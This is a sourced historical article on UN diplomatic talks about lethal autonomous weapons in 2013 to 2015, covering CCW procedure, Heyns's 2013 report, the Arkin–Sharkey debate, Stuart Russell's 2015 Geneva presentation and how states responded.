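# Artificial intelligence at the United Nations in 2015 and 2016, and the scientists who briefed diplomats

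## United Nations forums, their rules, and the first talks on autonomous weapons (2013 to 2014)

In 2015 and 2016, researchers spoke to diplomats at the United Nations about two different problems with artificial intelligence (AI). In Geneva, members of a treaty on conventional weapons were discussing machines that could select and attack targets on their own. In New York, a briefing at UN headquarters in October 2015 covered the risks of advanced AI in general. Speakers at these meetings included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. The Geneva talks began in May 2014 and can be traced to a human rights report of April 2013.

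Autonomous weapons are mainly a problem of war and its law. Diplomats wanted to know whether such a weapon could tell a soldier from a civilian, and who would answer for it when it killed the wrong person. Even a weapon with very little intelligence can raise these questions. AI safety is the problem of keeping AI systems in any field, including systems more capable than people, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Christof Heyns, the UN human rights expert who started the diplomatic discussion, wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that "sentient robots, or strong artificial intelligence are not currently in the picture".

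### The weapons treaty and how it decides

The forum in Geneva was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The United States counted 118 member states in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014). The main text contains only general provisions, and the bans and limits are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest.

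Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how to add a protocol. Any member may propose one. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other members whether to hold a conference on the proposal, and must call one if a majority of at least eighteen members agrees. All states may attend, including those outside the treaty. If the conference agrees on a text, the protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent.

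A majority of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can start a negotiation, but members adopt a text only by consensus, which means that no state party objects. This gives each of the major military powers a veto, which keeps them in the talks. States that lost patience with the rule have negotiated elsewhere. Work on landmines in the 1990s and on cluster munitions in the 2000s began in the CCW, but the treaties that banned those weapons came out of separate negotiations.

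The members meet once a year, and about every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting. Either gathering can set up further talks by adopting a mandate, an agreed text that fixes what a meeting may discuss, for how long, and what it may produce. Much of the diplomacy goes into negotiating that text. The talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 were informal meetings of experts, which is one of the weaker formats. Invited specialists give presentations, states debate them, and the chair writes a report in a personal capacity, which no state has to accept. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the members only took "note" of the chairs' reports from the three meetings, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without agreeing to them.

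A Group of Governmental Experts is a more formal body, in which government delegations negotiate their own conclusions. The CCW members created one on autonomous weapons in December 2016. Despite the group's name, governments can send anyone, and they mostly send diplomats, lawyers and military officers.

Supporters of a ban most often cited the precedent of Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) presents it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it, and the 2016 Review Conference still reported no confirmed use. The precedent may not fully apply to autonomous weapons, because a blinding laser is a single kind of device with a single purpose, whereas autonomy is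 a capacity that engineers can add to many weapons, and much of the technology is civilian. Protocol IV also lets armies use other lasers if they take precautions. States disagreed about the comparison at the first expert meeting in 2014. The fullest account of that meeting is by Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a ban since 2013. Her *Report on Activities* (2014) records that Ecuador called Protocol IV an excellent example to follow, and that the Czech Republic replied that autonomous weapons were nothing like blinding lasers.

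### Other UN bodies, and how a scientist could reach diplomats

Two other bodies took up autonomous weapons in 2013. The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a seat in it, and it meets in New York each October. It drafts resolutions and sends them to the full Assembly by majority vote, so one state cannot block them. These resolutions can ask for studies, urge states to act or call for treaty negotiations, but they cannot themselves prohibit a weapon.

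The Human Rights Council meets in Geneva and has 47 member states, which the General Assembly elects. It too can decide by majority. It can appoint independent experts, order inquiries, convene panels and call on governments to change their conduct, but its resolutions do not bind them.

The best way for a scientist to address governments at the Geneva talks was as an expert invited by the chair. Invited experts spoke to all the delegations in the main session and then took their questions. Russell spoke at the CCW as an invited expert in April 2015. Side events were easier to arrange. These are briefings held alongside an official meeting, often over lunch, where attendance is optional and no decisions can be made. The campaign's four side events in May 2014 each attracted more than 100 delegates. At one of them, the political scientist Charli Carpenter presented a poll of 1,000 Americans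 in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons.

Scientists could also come as members of a campaign group's delegation. The campaign had a nameplate in the hall, and its member groups could make statements, circulate papers and approach diplomats between sessions. One of those groups, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of roboticists and other academics, sent ten people in 2014. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and the philosopher Peter Asaro were on the campaign's delegation list and also spoke at the chair's invitation, so diplomats heard them as specialists but could also know them as advocates of a ban.

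### What the terms mean

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns used nearly the same words in 2013 to define what he called "lethal autonomous robotics", and pointed out that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, both endorsed the definition. States never settled on it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledged in *Autonomous weapon systems technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects* (2014) that there was no internationally agreed definition.

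Read literally, the common definition could cover weapons that armed forces already own. The Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy finds and attacks radar transmitters after launch. France told the 2014 meeting that autonomy implied a lack of human supervision, unpredictable action and a capacity to adapt to a changing environment. It excluded existing automated or remotely controlled systems, so its definition covered only future weapons. The ICRC suggested that states stop trying to separate "automated" from "autonomous" weapons and instead examine how any weapon performs the critical functions of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. The definition a delegation chose largely determined whether a ban would restrict its own armed forces.

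Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must keep real control over the choice of targets and each use of force. The British group Article 36 promoted it and explained in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that it had the advantage of turning the debate towards what people must do, which concerns every state, and away from advanced technology that only a few could build. A commander who approves each shot has more control than one who launches a weapon into an area for an hour, but the phrase alone does not specify how much control is enough.

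Article 36 takes its name from a provision of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The provision requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, a process called a weapons review. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results. Heyns described the process as "one of internal introspection, not external inspection". The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1947.

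### Heyns's report and the mandate of 2013

Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, one of the Human Rights Council's independent experts. In his report of April 2013, he called for a pause. Human Rights Watch had argued for a ban in *Losing Humanity* five months earlier, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started the same month as his report, but Heyns did not adopt their position outright.

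Heyns took seriously the argument that robots might fight more lawfully than people. Robots do not act out of panic, revenge or fear, and do not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and hold its fire until someone fired on it. Heyns cited Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a military robot within the law. For the opposing argument, he drew on Sharkey and others. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. A robot might not recognise that a man is wounded or surrendering, and in a guerrilla war a combatant may be identifiable only from his behaviour. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with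 the expected military advantage. That judgement changes from hour to hour, and lawyers measure it against what a reasonable commander would do.

Heyns concluded that autonomous weapons would probably meet these standards in some settings and fail in others. A machine that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet them, but one that has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

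Even much better engineering would not resolve several of Heyns's objections. If a state can fight without risking its soldiers, it may go to war more readily, and total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. It might also be impossible to hold the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander responsible. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it, and few commanders would understand the software. Finally, Heyns asked whether it is simply wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. He called this an "overriding consideration" because, if the answer is yes, no degree of technical competence can make the weapon acceptable. Evidence from roboticists could help diplomats with distinction and proportionality, but much less with the moral question.

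He asked the Council to call for national moratoria on the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of these weapons until states agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a high-level panel of specialists in fields such as robotics, computer science, law, ethics and military operations to report within a year.

The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes this as the first time states had discussed the issue in an international forum. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions* (2013), the official press summary, Pakistan recommended prohibition, arguing that restricting the weapons would be impossible once they existed. The United Kingdom said that existing law was sufficient and it would not support a ban. The United States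 said the issue was not entirely new, since some missiles with an autonomous mode had been in use for decades. China wanted further study. Brazil supported Heyns's panel, and Switzerland proposed a high-level group of its own.

Much of the debate was about whether the Council should deal with weapons at all. The European Union, Austria, France, the United Kingdom and the United States all thought the Council was the wrong place for the subject, and the European Union and France pointed to the UN's arms control bodies instead. Their argument was fair, since those bodies had the military expertise. But moving the issue to the CCW took it from a body that can vote to one where any member can block a decision. It also sidelined one of Heyns's concerns, the use of such machines by police or against demonstrators, because the CCW deals with armed conflict. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015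 CCW meeting on killer robots* noted that by the spring of 2015 no state had proposed a specific action in the Council.

In October 2013 sixteen states told the First Committee that they favoured taking up autonomous weapons in the CCW. France, which was to chair that year's CCW meeting, prepared the proposal, and the members adopted it by consensus on 15 November. The mandate, which UNODA reproduces in *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, provided for four days of informal talks on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair was to report "under his own responsibility", and the meeting of experts had no authority to negotiate or make recommendations.

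Wareham stressed that one objection would have been enough to block the talks, and that the campaign could not be sure of the result beforehand. The modest terms probably helped, because a government that opposed any new law gave up nothing by agreeing to four days of discussion. Still, the agreement came quickly for a disarmament forum. Between May and November 2013, 44 states spoke publicly on autonomous weapons for the first time.

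### The first meeting of experts, May 2014

Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the meeting, which ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 in Geneva. Attendance is usually given as 87 states, though Wareham also gives 86 governments in the same document. The UN secretariat called the turnout a record for such a meeting. Wareham counted 18 expert presenters, Article 36 counted 17 people in 18 slots, and both found that none was a woman. Norway complained about this from the floor. Article 36 began a list of men who promised not to join all-male panels in its field.

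Raja Chatila, a roboticist at France's national research centre, opened the technical session. He broke autonomy down into four steps: collecting data through sensors, interpreting it, deciding, and acting. Each step can be simple or complex, so autonomy is a matter of degree. He cautioned that complex tasks in changing situations required a real-time understanding of events that machines would not achieve in the near future. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorted existing weapons by the amount of human control, by complexity and by the task the machine performs. He asked delegates not to speak of machines as if they made decisions, since machines respond to inputs. The US delegation agreed and drew a legal point from this, that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it senses against them. If that is right, a human decision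 lies behind every shot. Critics of the weapons doubted that a decision made so far in advance, and in such general terms, should count.

Arkin and Sharkey then held a debate, which Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists as "The pros and cons of LAWS". They had been arguing about the subject in public for years.

Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that scientists had a duty to look for ways of reducing "man's inhumanity to man through technology". He argued that robots could be faster and smarter than people and, if engineers developed them properly, could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers can, which would save civilian lives. He thought a ban would rule this out before anyone had tested it. But he also said that no state should deploy an autonomous weapon unless the weapon could comply with humanitarian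 law, and he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on what they were regulating and researchers had found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

Sharkey answered that decades of research and funding had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish civilians from combatants. Proportionality was even harder, he argued, because it takes the judgement of an experienced commander, and no formula exists for weighing military advantage against lost civilian lives. Computer systems also fail, and enemies can interfere with them. He disputed what he saw as a premise of Arkin's case, that a single country would use a few such weapons in limited circumstances. If the weapons worked, many countries would have them. Nobody could predict what would happen when machines from opposing sides met, or how one would behave against an enemy trying to fool it. Sharkey proposed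 replacing the yes-or-no question about autonomy with a scale of five levels of human supervision over targeting.

Neither Arkin nor Sharkey wanted armies to field the weapons in 2014, so they were closer on immediate policy than the billing suggests. They disagreed about the future and about what to compare. Arkin compared a robot that did not yet exist with soldiers whose failings are well documented. Sharkey compared the machines of the day with the requirements of the law, then considered what would follow if everyone had them. Sharkey's account of the existing technology was better supported, and Chatila had just said something similar, but neither man could show whether research would eventually solve the problem.

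The chair opened the floor, and after a silence Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, spoke first. She asked when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Sierra Leone's delegation asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about a machine that takes human life. A Chinese delegate, speaking for himself, worried that people were designing ever more lethal ways of killing.

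On the legal panel the next day, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli all argued that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves and that existing law could deal with them. Sassòli assumed that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants, the point in dispute between Arkin and Sharkey. The ICRC observed that the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns", and Human Rights Watch told the meeting that other lawyers disagreed with the panel. Asaro, speaking on ethics, argued that a machine cannot consider the value of a human life and so should never have the authority to end one.

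The speakers with military experience showed little enthusiasm for the weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces said that no one was planning to deploy them. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy expected the weapons to bring short-term advantages and a gradual loss of human control, and he suggested limits on the number of machines and on machines smaller than a person.

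Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No government said that it was developing fully autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel saw possible advantages in them. Many delegations supported human control, but India found the idea vague. The United States thought that "meaningful human control" failed to capture the full range of human involvement in designing and using a weapon, and preferred its own policy's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgement". Pakistan also distrusted the term "meaningful human control" and would not accept it as a substitute for a ban.

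In his four-page report, Simon-Michel wrote that most delegations had come away with a better understanding of the subject but thought it too early to agree on a definition or to say where the talks should lead. He listed the options that speakers had raised, from exchanging information and best practices to a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban, and recorded that many delegations wanted the talks to continue.

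The campaigners read more agreement about human control into his report than it contained. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* found in it an "emerging consensus" around the concept. The draft that Article 36 quotes records only that many speakers had stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", and that others had said it needed further study.

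In November 2014 the members discussed whether to hold further talks. The United States said it saw value in continuing, and the members agreed, again by consensus, to hold a second informal meeting of experts from 13 to 17 April 2015, one day longer than the first. As before, the meeting was to produce only a report from the chair.

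## April 2015: artificial intelligence researchers address the weapons talks in Geneva

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second informal meeting of experts, which opened on 13 April 2015. He had invited thirty specialists, ten of them women, to introduce the sessions, compared with eighteen specialists the year before. Wareham counted 90 countries in attendance, while Morley (2015) reported 88 in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*. According to UN Geneva, Biontino had proposed "a more policy-oriented discussion" than in 2014.

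Outside organisations had been working on the meeting for months. Campaigners met Biontino in January and gave him an eight-page dossier of women he could invite. Three people from the campaign's member groups, Maya Brehm, Bonnie Docherty and Heather Roff, later spoke as invited experts in a personal capacity. Paul Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote a primer for delegates, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), which recommended that states go on to examine strategic stability, meaning the risk that the weapons would make wars more likely or harder to contain. Scharre and Michael Horowitz were also among the thirty experts.

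Technology took up a small part of the week. According to UNODA's timetable, eight of the thirty experts spoke in the two technical sessions, and three of those eight discussed the military case for the weapons. Most of the other speakers dealt with law, ethics, security or the meaning of human control.

There was no live webcast. Wareham's account is the fullest. She compiled it from posted statements and from notes taken in the room by campaigners, including Docherty, who was also an invited expert. Her account of the American and Indian positions fits the texts those delegations published, but her summary sometimes goes further than the speeches she lists.

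### Russell's presentation

Stuart Russell gave the first expert talk of the week, on Monday afternoon. He had written the leading textbook on AI with Peter Norvig of Google, and had spent more than a decade working on verification for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. He also had ties to the campaign. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch, on whose Northern California committee he sat, had asked for his support in February 2013. He first suggested a professional code forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people. In Geneva, his tasks were to clarify what "autonomy" meant, judge whether the weapons could be built, and weigh the case for and against them.

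Mark Gubrud, who was there for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described Russell's talk that week in a post for The New Atlantis (2015). Russell's *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (2019), made to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, follows the outline of his Geneva addresses. Gubrud's account and Russell's later ones give much the same reasoning, though Russell may not have used all of the later examples and phrases in 2015.

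Russell explained autonomy by comparison with a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and it calculates from the board where to move and which enemy pieces to take. An autonomous weapon selects targets in the same sense, using what its sensors detect after launch, which the person launching it does not know at the time. This does not require self-awareness, malice or even learning. Russell thought that delegations had held up the talks by treating autonomy as a mysterious property.

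The chess comparison works well as a definition, but it does not settle who decided to kill. Two days later Israel told the meeting that such weapons "will not actually be making decisions", because they would operate as people had designed and programmed them. Israel and Russell could have agreed on every technical fact about a weapon and still disagreed about this. Israel found human judgement in the programming, the testing, the approval and the order to deploy. Russell wanted to know whether a person with enough information about the situation had judged the particular attack. The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of identifying the enemy, because a chess program never has to work out which pieces are its opponent's.

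Russell argued that autonomous weapons were feasible because engineers had already demonstrated all the component technologies: flight control, navigation, indoor and outdoor mapping and exploration, obstacle avoidance, detecting and tracking people, tactical planning, and coordination among many machines. Remotely piloted aircraft already carried weapons. Gubrud heard him tell the delegates that machines had reached human-level performance in recognising faces and objects across a thousand categories, and were better than people at controlling aircraft in flight. Russell later added that a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must hardly ever make a mistake, while armed forces would accept a weapon that worked 80% of the time.

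This was good evidence that someone could soon build a weapon that finds and attacks people, but weaker evidence that it could operate lawfully. An army might accept a failure rate of 20%, but under humanitarian law it matters a great deal who is hit when the weapon fails. Recognising a surrender, a difficulty Heyns had raised in 2013, is also much harder than recognising an object. Russell later accepted part of this argument. He wrote in 2019 that AI systems probably could not judge proportionality, and in 2022 that software better than people at identifying legitimate targets was probably not possible in 2015.

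Estimates of how soon such weapons could exist differed more than tenfold. Human Rights Watch and a group of twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners had said they could be developed within 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" in certain scenarios, yet the British delegation in Geneva said lethal autonomous weapons "may never exist". Much of the disagreement was probably about definitions. The ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", far more than the roboticists had in mind. Russell gave no names or calculations for the 18-month figure, so it is best read as the informal opinion of people who knew the components well.

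Russell also told the delegates that physics, not AI, would limit what the weapons could do. He repeated this the following month in a comment in *Nature*, which Elektor Magazine's *Killer Robots* quotes. He wrote that limits on range, speed and payload would constrain the machines more than any deficiency in their software. If he was right, arguments based on the weapons' errors, which made up much of Noel Sharkey's case against them in 2014, would weaken as the software improved. The physical limits would remain, but they would constrain each machine without restricting how many a state could build.

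He then criticised the discussion for focusing on whether the weapons likely to appear in the near term would be acceptable. He wanted delegates to ask "what is the end point of the arms race", and whether that end point was desirable for the human race.

He argued that a remotely piloted drone needs a person to choose its targets, so the number of trained people limits the number of attacks. An autonomous weapon does not need one, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Once the major powers began mass production, the weapons would become cheap and reach the international arms market. Other governments and armed groups could then buy them and attack on a scale that had previously required an army. Attacks could also grow gradually from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand, without the clear threshold that has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

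This argument depends little on whether the weapons comply with the law. Even if each weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly, the spread of such weapons could still make every country less safe. Russell chose this argument partly for tactical reasons. He doubted that moral appeals would move the governments that mattered most, particularly as each distrusted the morality of the others, so he appealed to their self-interest.

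Russell considered two arguments for autonomous weapons. Some people hoped that robots would fight robots and spare human soldiers. Russell wrote that if this were realistic, states could also settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks, but wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. He took more seriously the claim, which he associated with the American and British delegations, that automated targeting would protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. That claim assumes that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they had used drones. If more parties used the weapons, more often and in less clear-cut settings, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack was more precise.

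Russell's case is weakest where it moves from the danger to the remedy. A government could accept everything he said about the end point and still believe that its rivals would reach it whatever it did. Russell answered by pointing out that American biologists and chemists had warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing, and that Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. But biological weapons were hard to aim and of doubtful use in battle, so the United States gave up less than it would by renouncing a precise weapon that its generals might want.

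In his later writing, Russell calls autonomous weapons "weapons of mass destruction", but Gubrud's account of the talk does not include the phrase. On the Wednesday of that week, a Chinese delegate said it was too early to conclude whether autonomous weapons would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Gubrud records one link to AI safety in the talk: Russell asked whether people should begin by arming AI, given the long-term concerns about whether they could control it.

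Brazil, Canada, China, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and Gubrud's committee asked questions afterwards, most of them practical. Canada asked how the weapons would fit into deterrence, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human in the loop. China raised cyberattacks. The British delegate asked what a machine should do when every available choice is bad and making no decision is the worst. None of the questions that Wareham summarises directly addressed the end point.

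When asked where his field stood, Russell said that AI researchers were in the process of taking a position, and that staying silent would put the field's reputation at risk. They took a position in an open letter that July. Russell told the delegates that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI, and that defining autonomy was "straight-forward". He also said that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. This last claim was optimistic, because states guard their military software and an inspector's finding holds only until the next update. He warned in 2019 that software updates could change the balance between robot-armed countries overnight.

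### Risk, control and software failure

Scharre spoke in the same session. He had worked at the Pentagon for five years and helped shape the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. In the text of his talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he distinguished systems by the human's role. In a semi-autonomous system, the human is "in the loop", and the machine acts, then stops and waits for the person to take a positive step. In a supervised system, the human is "on the loop", and the machine continues unless the person intervenes. Such supervision is of little use if the machine acts faster than the person can follow.

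According to Gubrud, Scharre gave two reasons for keeping people involved. A person can act as a "human fuse" who stops a system when it goes wrong, and as a "moral agent" who is responsible for the decision. Scharre was especially concerned about what would happen when the systems of hostile states met. Since governments keep their algorithms secret, neither side would know how the other's machines would respond. Gubrud had been making a similar argument for years, using the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index briefly lost almost a tenth of its value. The market recovered most of the loss, but the damage from a "flash war" between nuclear powers might be irreversible.

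Both men feared the same accident but proposed different remedies. Scharre wanted governments to negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems. Gubrud asked from the floor whether such talks would amount to legalising the weapons, and argued that it was better not to create the danger. He conceded that if states did deploy opposing networks of such weapons, he would want them to be talking. The dispute therefore depended on whether a ban was attainable. Scharre's rules would be useful without a ban, but they would have to work among states that had strong reasons to hide what their systems could do.

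Andrea Omicini of the University of Bologna spoke between Russell and Scharre. APICe's *2015 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists his talk as "The Distributed Autonomy", with a subtitle on the software abstractions and technologies behind autonomous systems. When many programs share information and tasks, instead of a single machine choosing a target, the system's behaviour comes from their interaction, and it may be hard to find one point at which a person could exercise control.

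On Tuesday Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire explained how software fails. Some faults begin before anyone writes code, when the requirements are wrong or leave out a situation the system will meet. Programmers may then choose a bad algorithm or implement a good one incorrectly, and testers may miss the error. Even software that works as specified can fail when people use it in ways its designers did not expect, or when an attacker breaks into it. Ansell said such failures in a weapon could kill people unintentionally.

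Russell argued that engineers could put the components together without much difficulty, whereas Ansell described how hard it is to be sure that a complex system does only what its makers intend. Both can be right, which is more worrying than either point alone, because a state could build a weapon long before it could show that the weapon was reliable. Ireland asked whether a system that learned might acquire behaviour with unintended consequences. The United States answered such concerns by citing its 2012 policy, which it described as a minimum set of safeguards to reduce failures and prevent tampering. It also saw a military benefit in machines that could multiply a force's strength and keep soldiers out of danger.

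### The lawyers

William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University spoke on Wednesday afternoon. Like the legal panel of 2014, both argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and they rejected a ban or a moratorium. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, however it works. If an autonomous weapon could not meet them, a weapons review would show this and the state could not lawfully use it. On this view, a general ban would add nothing for weapons that could not meet the rules, and it would also forbid weapons that the law permits.

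Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC agreed that every state should carry out reviews, but she thought autonomous weapons raised too many issues to leave to reviews alone. Governments examining similar weapons separately might apply the law inconsistently, and some weapons might need to be banned outright. She wanted states to keep discussing the options together.

Several delegations pressed the same point. Brazil asked whether countries would end up with different benchmarks for military advantage and proportionality. India argued that without an agreed definition, a state could not tell when gradual upgrades had turned an old weapon into a new one that needed a review. China asked why states had concluded the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if national reviews were enough. It was a good question, since both treaties came after the duty to review weapons. Boothby and Jensen could have replied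 that those treaties banned weapons with known effects, while nobody could yet describe the effects of autonomous weapons.

Greece's delegate asked supporters of a ban what the legal basis for prohibiting the weapons would be if they could comply fully with humanitarian law. The only basis Greece could find was the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Greece disliked delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, but it doubted that such a general principle could support new binding rules. Human Rights Watch's representative replied that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary, and that states had adopted them anyway.

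Russell's argument offered another solution to the Greek problem, because states can ban a lawful weapon if they decide they are safer without it. Speakers in the legal session hardly discussed this. Gubrud's committee complained that the lawyers had discussed conduct in war and ignored whether the weapons would make unjust wars and arms races more likely.

### How states answered

No state said that it was developing fully autonomous weapons or that its armed forces would need them. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire them. Germany went further and ruled out developing or acquiring them, because it would not accept a system that made life-and-death decisions without any possibility of human intervention. Wareham names the United States and Israel as the only countries that explicitly kept the option open. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous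 Weapons Systems* gives the same list, but its wording is so close to Wareham's that it can hardly count as independent evidence.

The British delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack and said that a machine able to answer them was beyond current technology and "even that envisaged for the future". It said that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, but it also opposed any new law. If the weapons could never exist, Britain had little reason to oppose a ban unless it feared that others would define the banned weapons more broadly than it did. Russell's definition was much broader than the ministry's and would have covered machines that the British delegation did not count as autonomous.

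The United States wanted to avoid commitments. Michael Meier, who led its delegation, asked the meeting to "focus on increasing our understanding versus trying to decide possible outcomes". The Americans suggested that autonomous weapons might be useful in peacekeeping or in deterring human rights violations. In its statement of 16 April, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), the U.S. delegation accepted that human rights and national law would be vital to any discussion of the weapons' use by police or at borders. Israel asked states to keep "an open mind" and argued that careful use of the weapons might improve compliance with humanitarian law.

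Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine supported one for the first time. Egypt, which had supported a ban in 2014, was absent. Sri Lanka and Croatia wanted a prohibition to remain under discussion.

Meaningful human control attracted the most attention. Christof Heyns, who spoke on Thursday, welcomed "an emerging consensus" that the idea could separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Wareham writes in her summary that two-thirds of states referred to meaningful, effective or adequate human control in the opening debate. In her account of the debate itself, she writes that 18 of the 32 states that spoke, or 56%, showed interest in "meaningful human control". The summary's broader wording may explain the difference. She lists 19 states under the count of 18, including Greece, which did not speak in that debate.

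Heyns was right that many governments liked the idea, but they had not agreed on what the phrase meant or on a standard that an engineer or a commander could follow. France found the phrase "too vague" and preferred to talk about autonomy or predictability. In India's closing statement, *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Varma (2015) spoke of "wide divergences" and said it was unclear whether anyone could distinguish between oversight, review, control and judgement, or apply them across a weapon's life from design to use. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, called itself "equally confused". Switzerland observed that words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" have no meaning by themselves, and China warned against reading the silence of other states as support.

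Delegates came closest to Russell's question when they discussed security. The United Kingdom asked whether autonomous weapons could encourage arms races. India said they would turn Clausewitz on his head, and wondered how a state would know when to stop fighting if machines conducted a war meant to serve a political purpose. On Thursday a Chinese delegate asked Jean-Marc Rickli of King's College London about swarms that could attack a country or a city. Iraq reported that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market and asked how anyone would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. These concerns about numbers and proliferation were much like Russell's, but other speakers had raised them too, so his talk may not have prompted them.

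### China's opening statement

Gubrud wrote in his post that China, in its opening statement, called autonomous weapons a threat to humanity and noted the warnings of Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking about "superintelligent" AI escaping control. If his account is accurate, scientists had apparently influenced a permanent member of the Security Council, which brought AI safety into a discussion about weapons.

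The evidence for this is thin. UNODA's list of statements has a written text for most of the 32 states in the opening debate, but not for China, Brazil, Canada, Mexico or Palestine. Wareham's account confirms the general tone. She reports that China found the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" worrying, feared for the strategic balance, and thought it "better to take precautionary measures than deal with the aftermath", but she doesn't mention Russell or Hawking. Gubrud admitted that he had missed most of the opening statements while preparing his own, and he did not make clear whether he heard China's. He also overstated Croatia's support for a ban. He wrote that Croatia "unequivocally called for a legal ban", but Wareham quotes it as saying that a prohibition "should not be something unthinkable".

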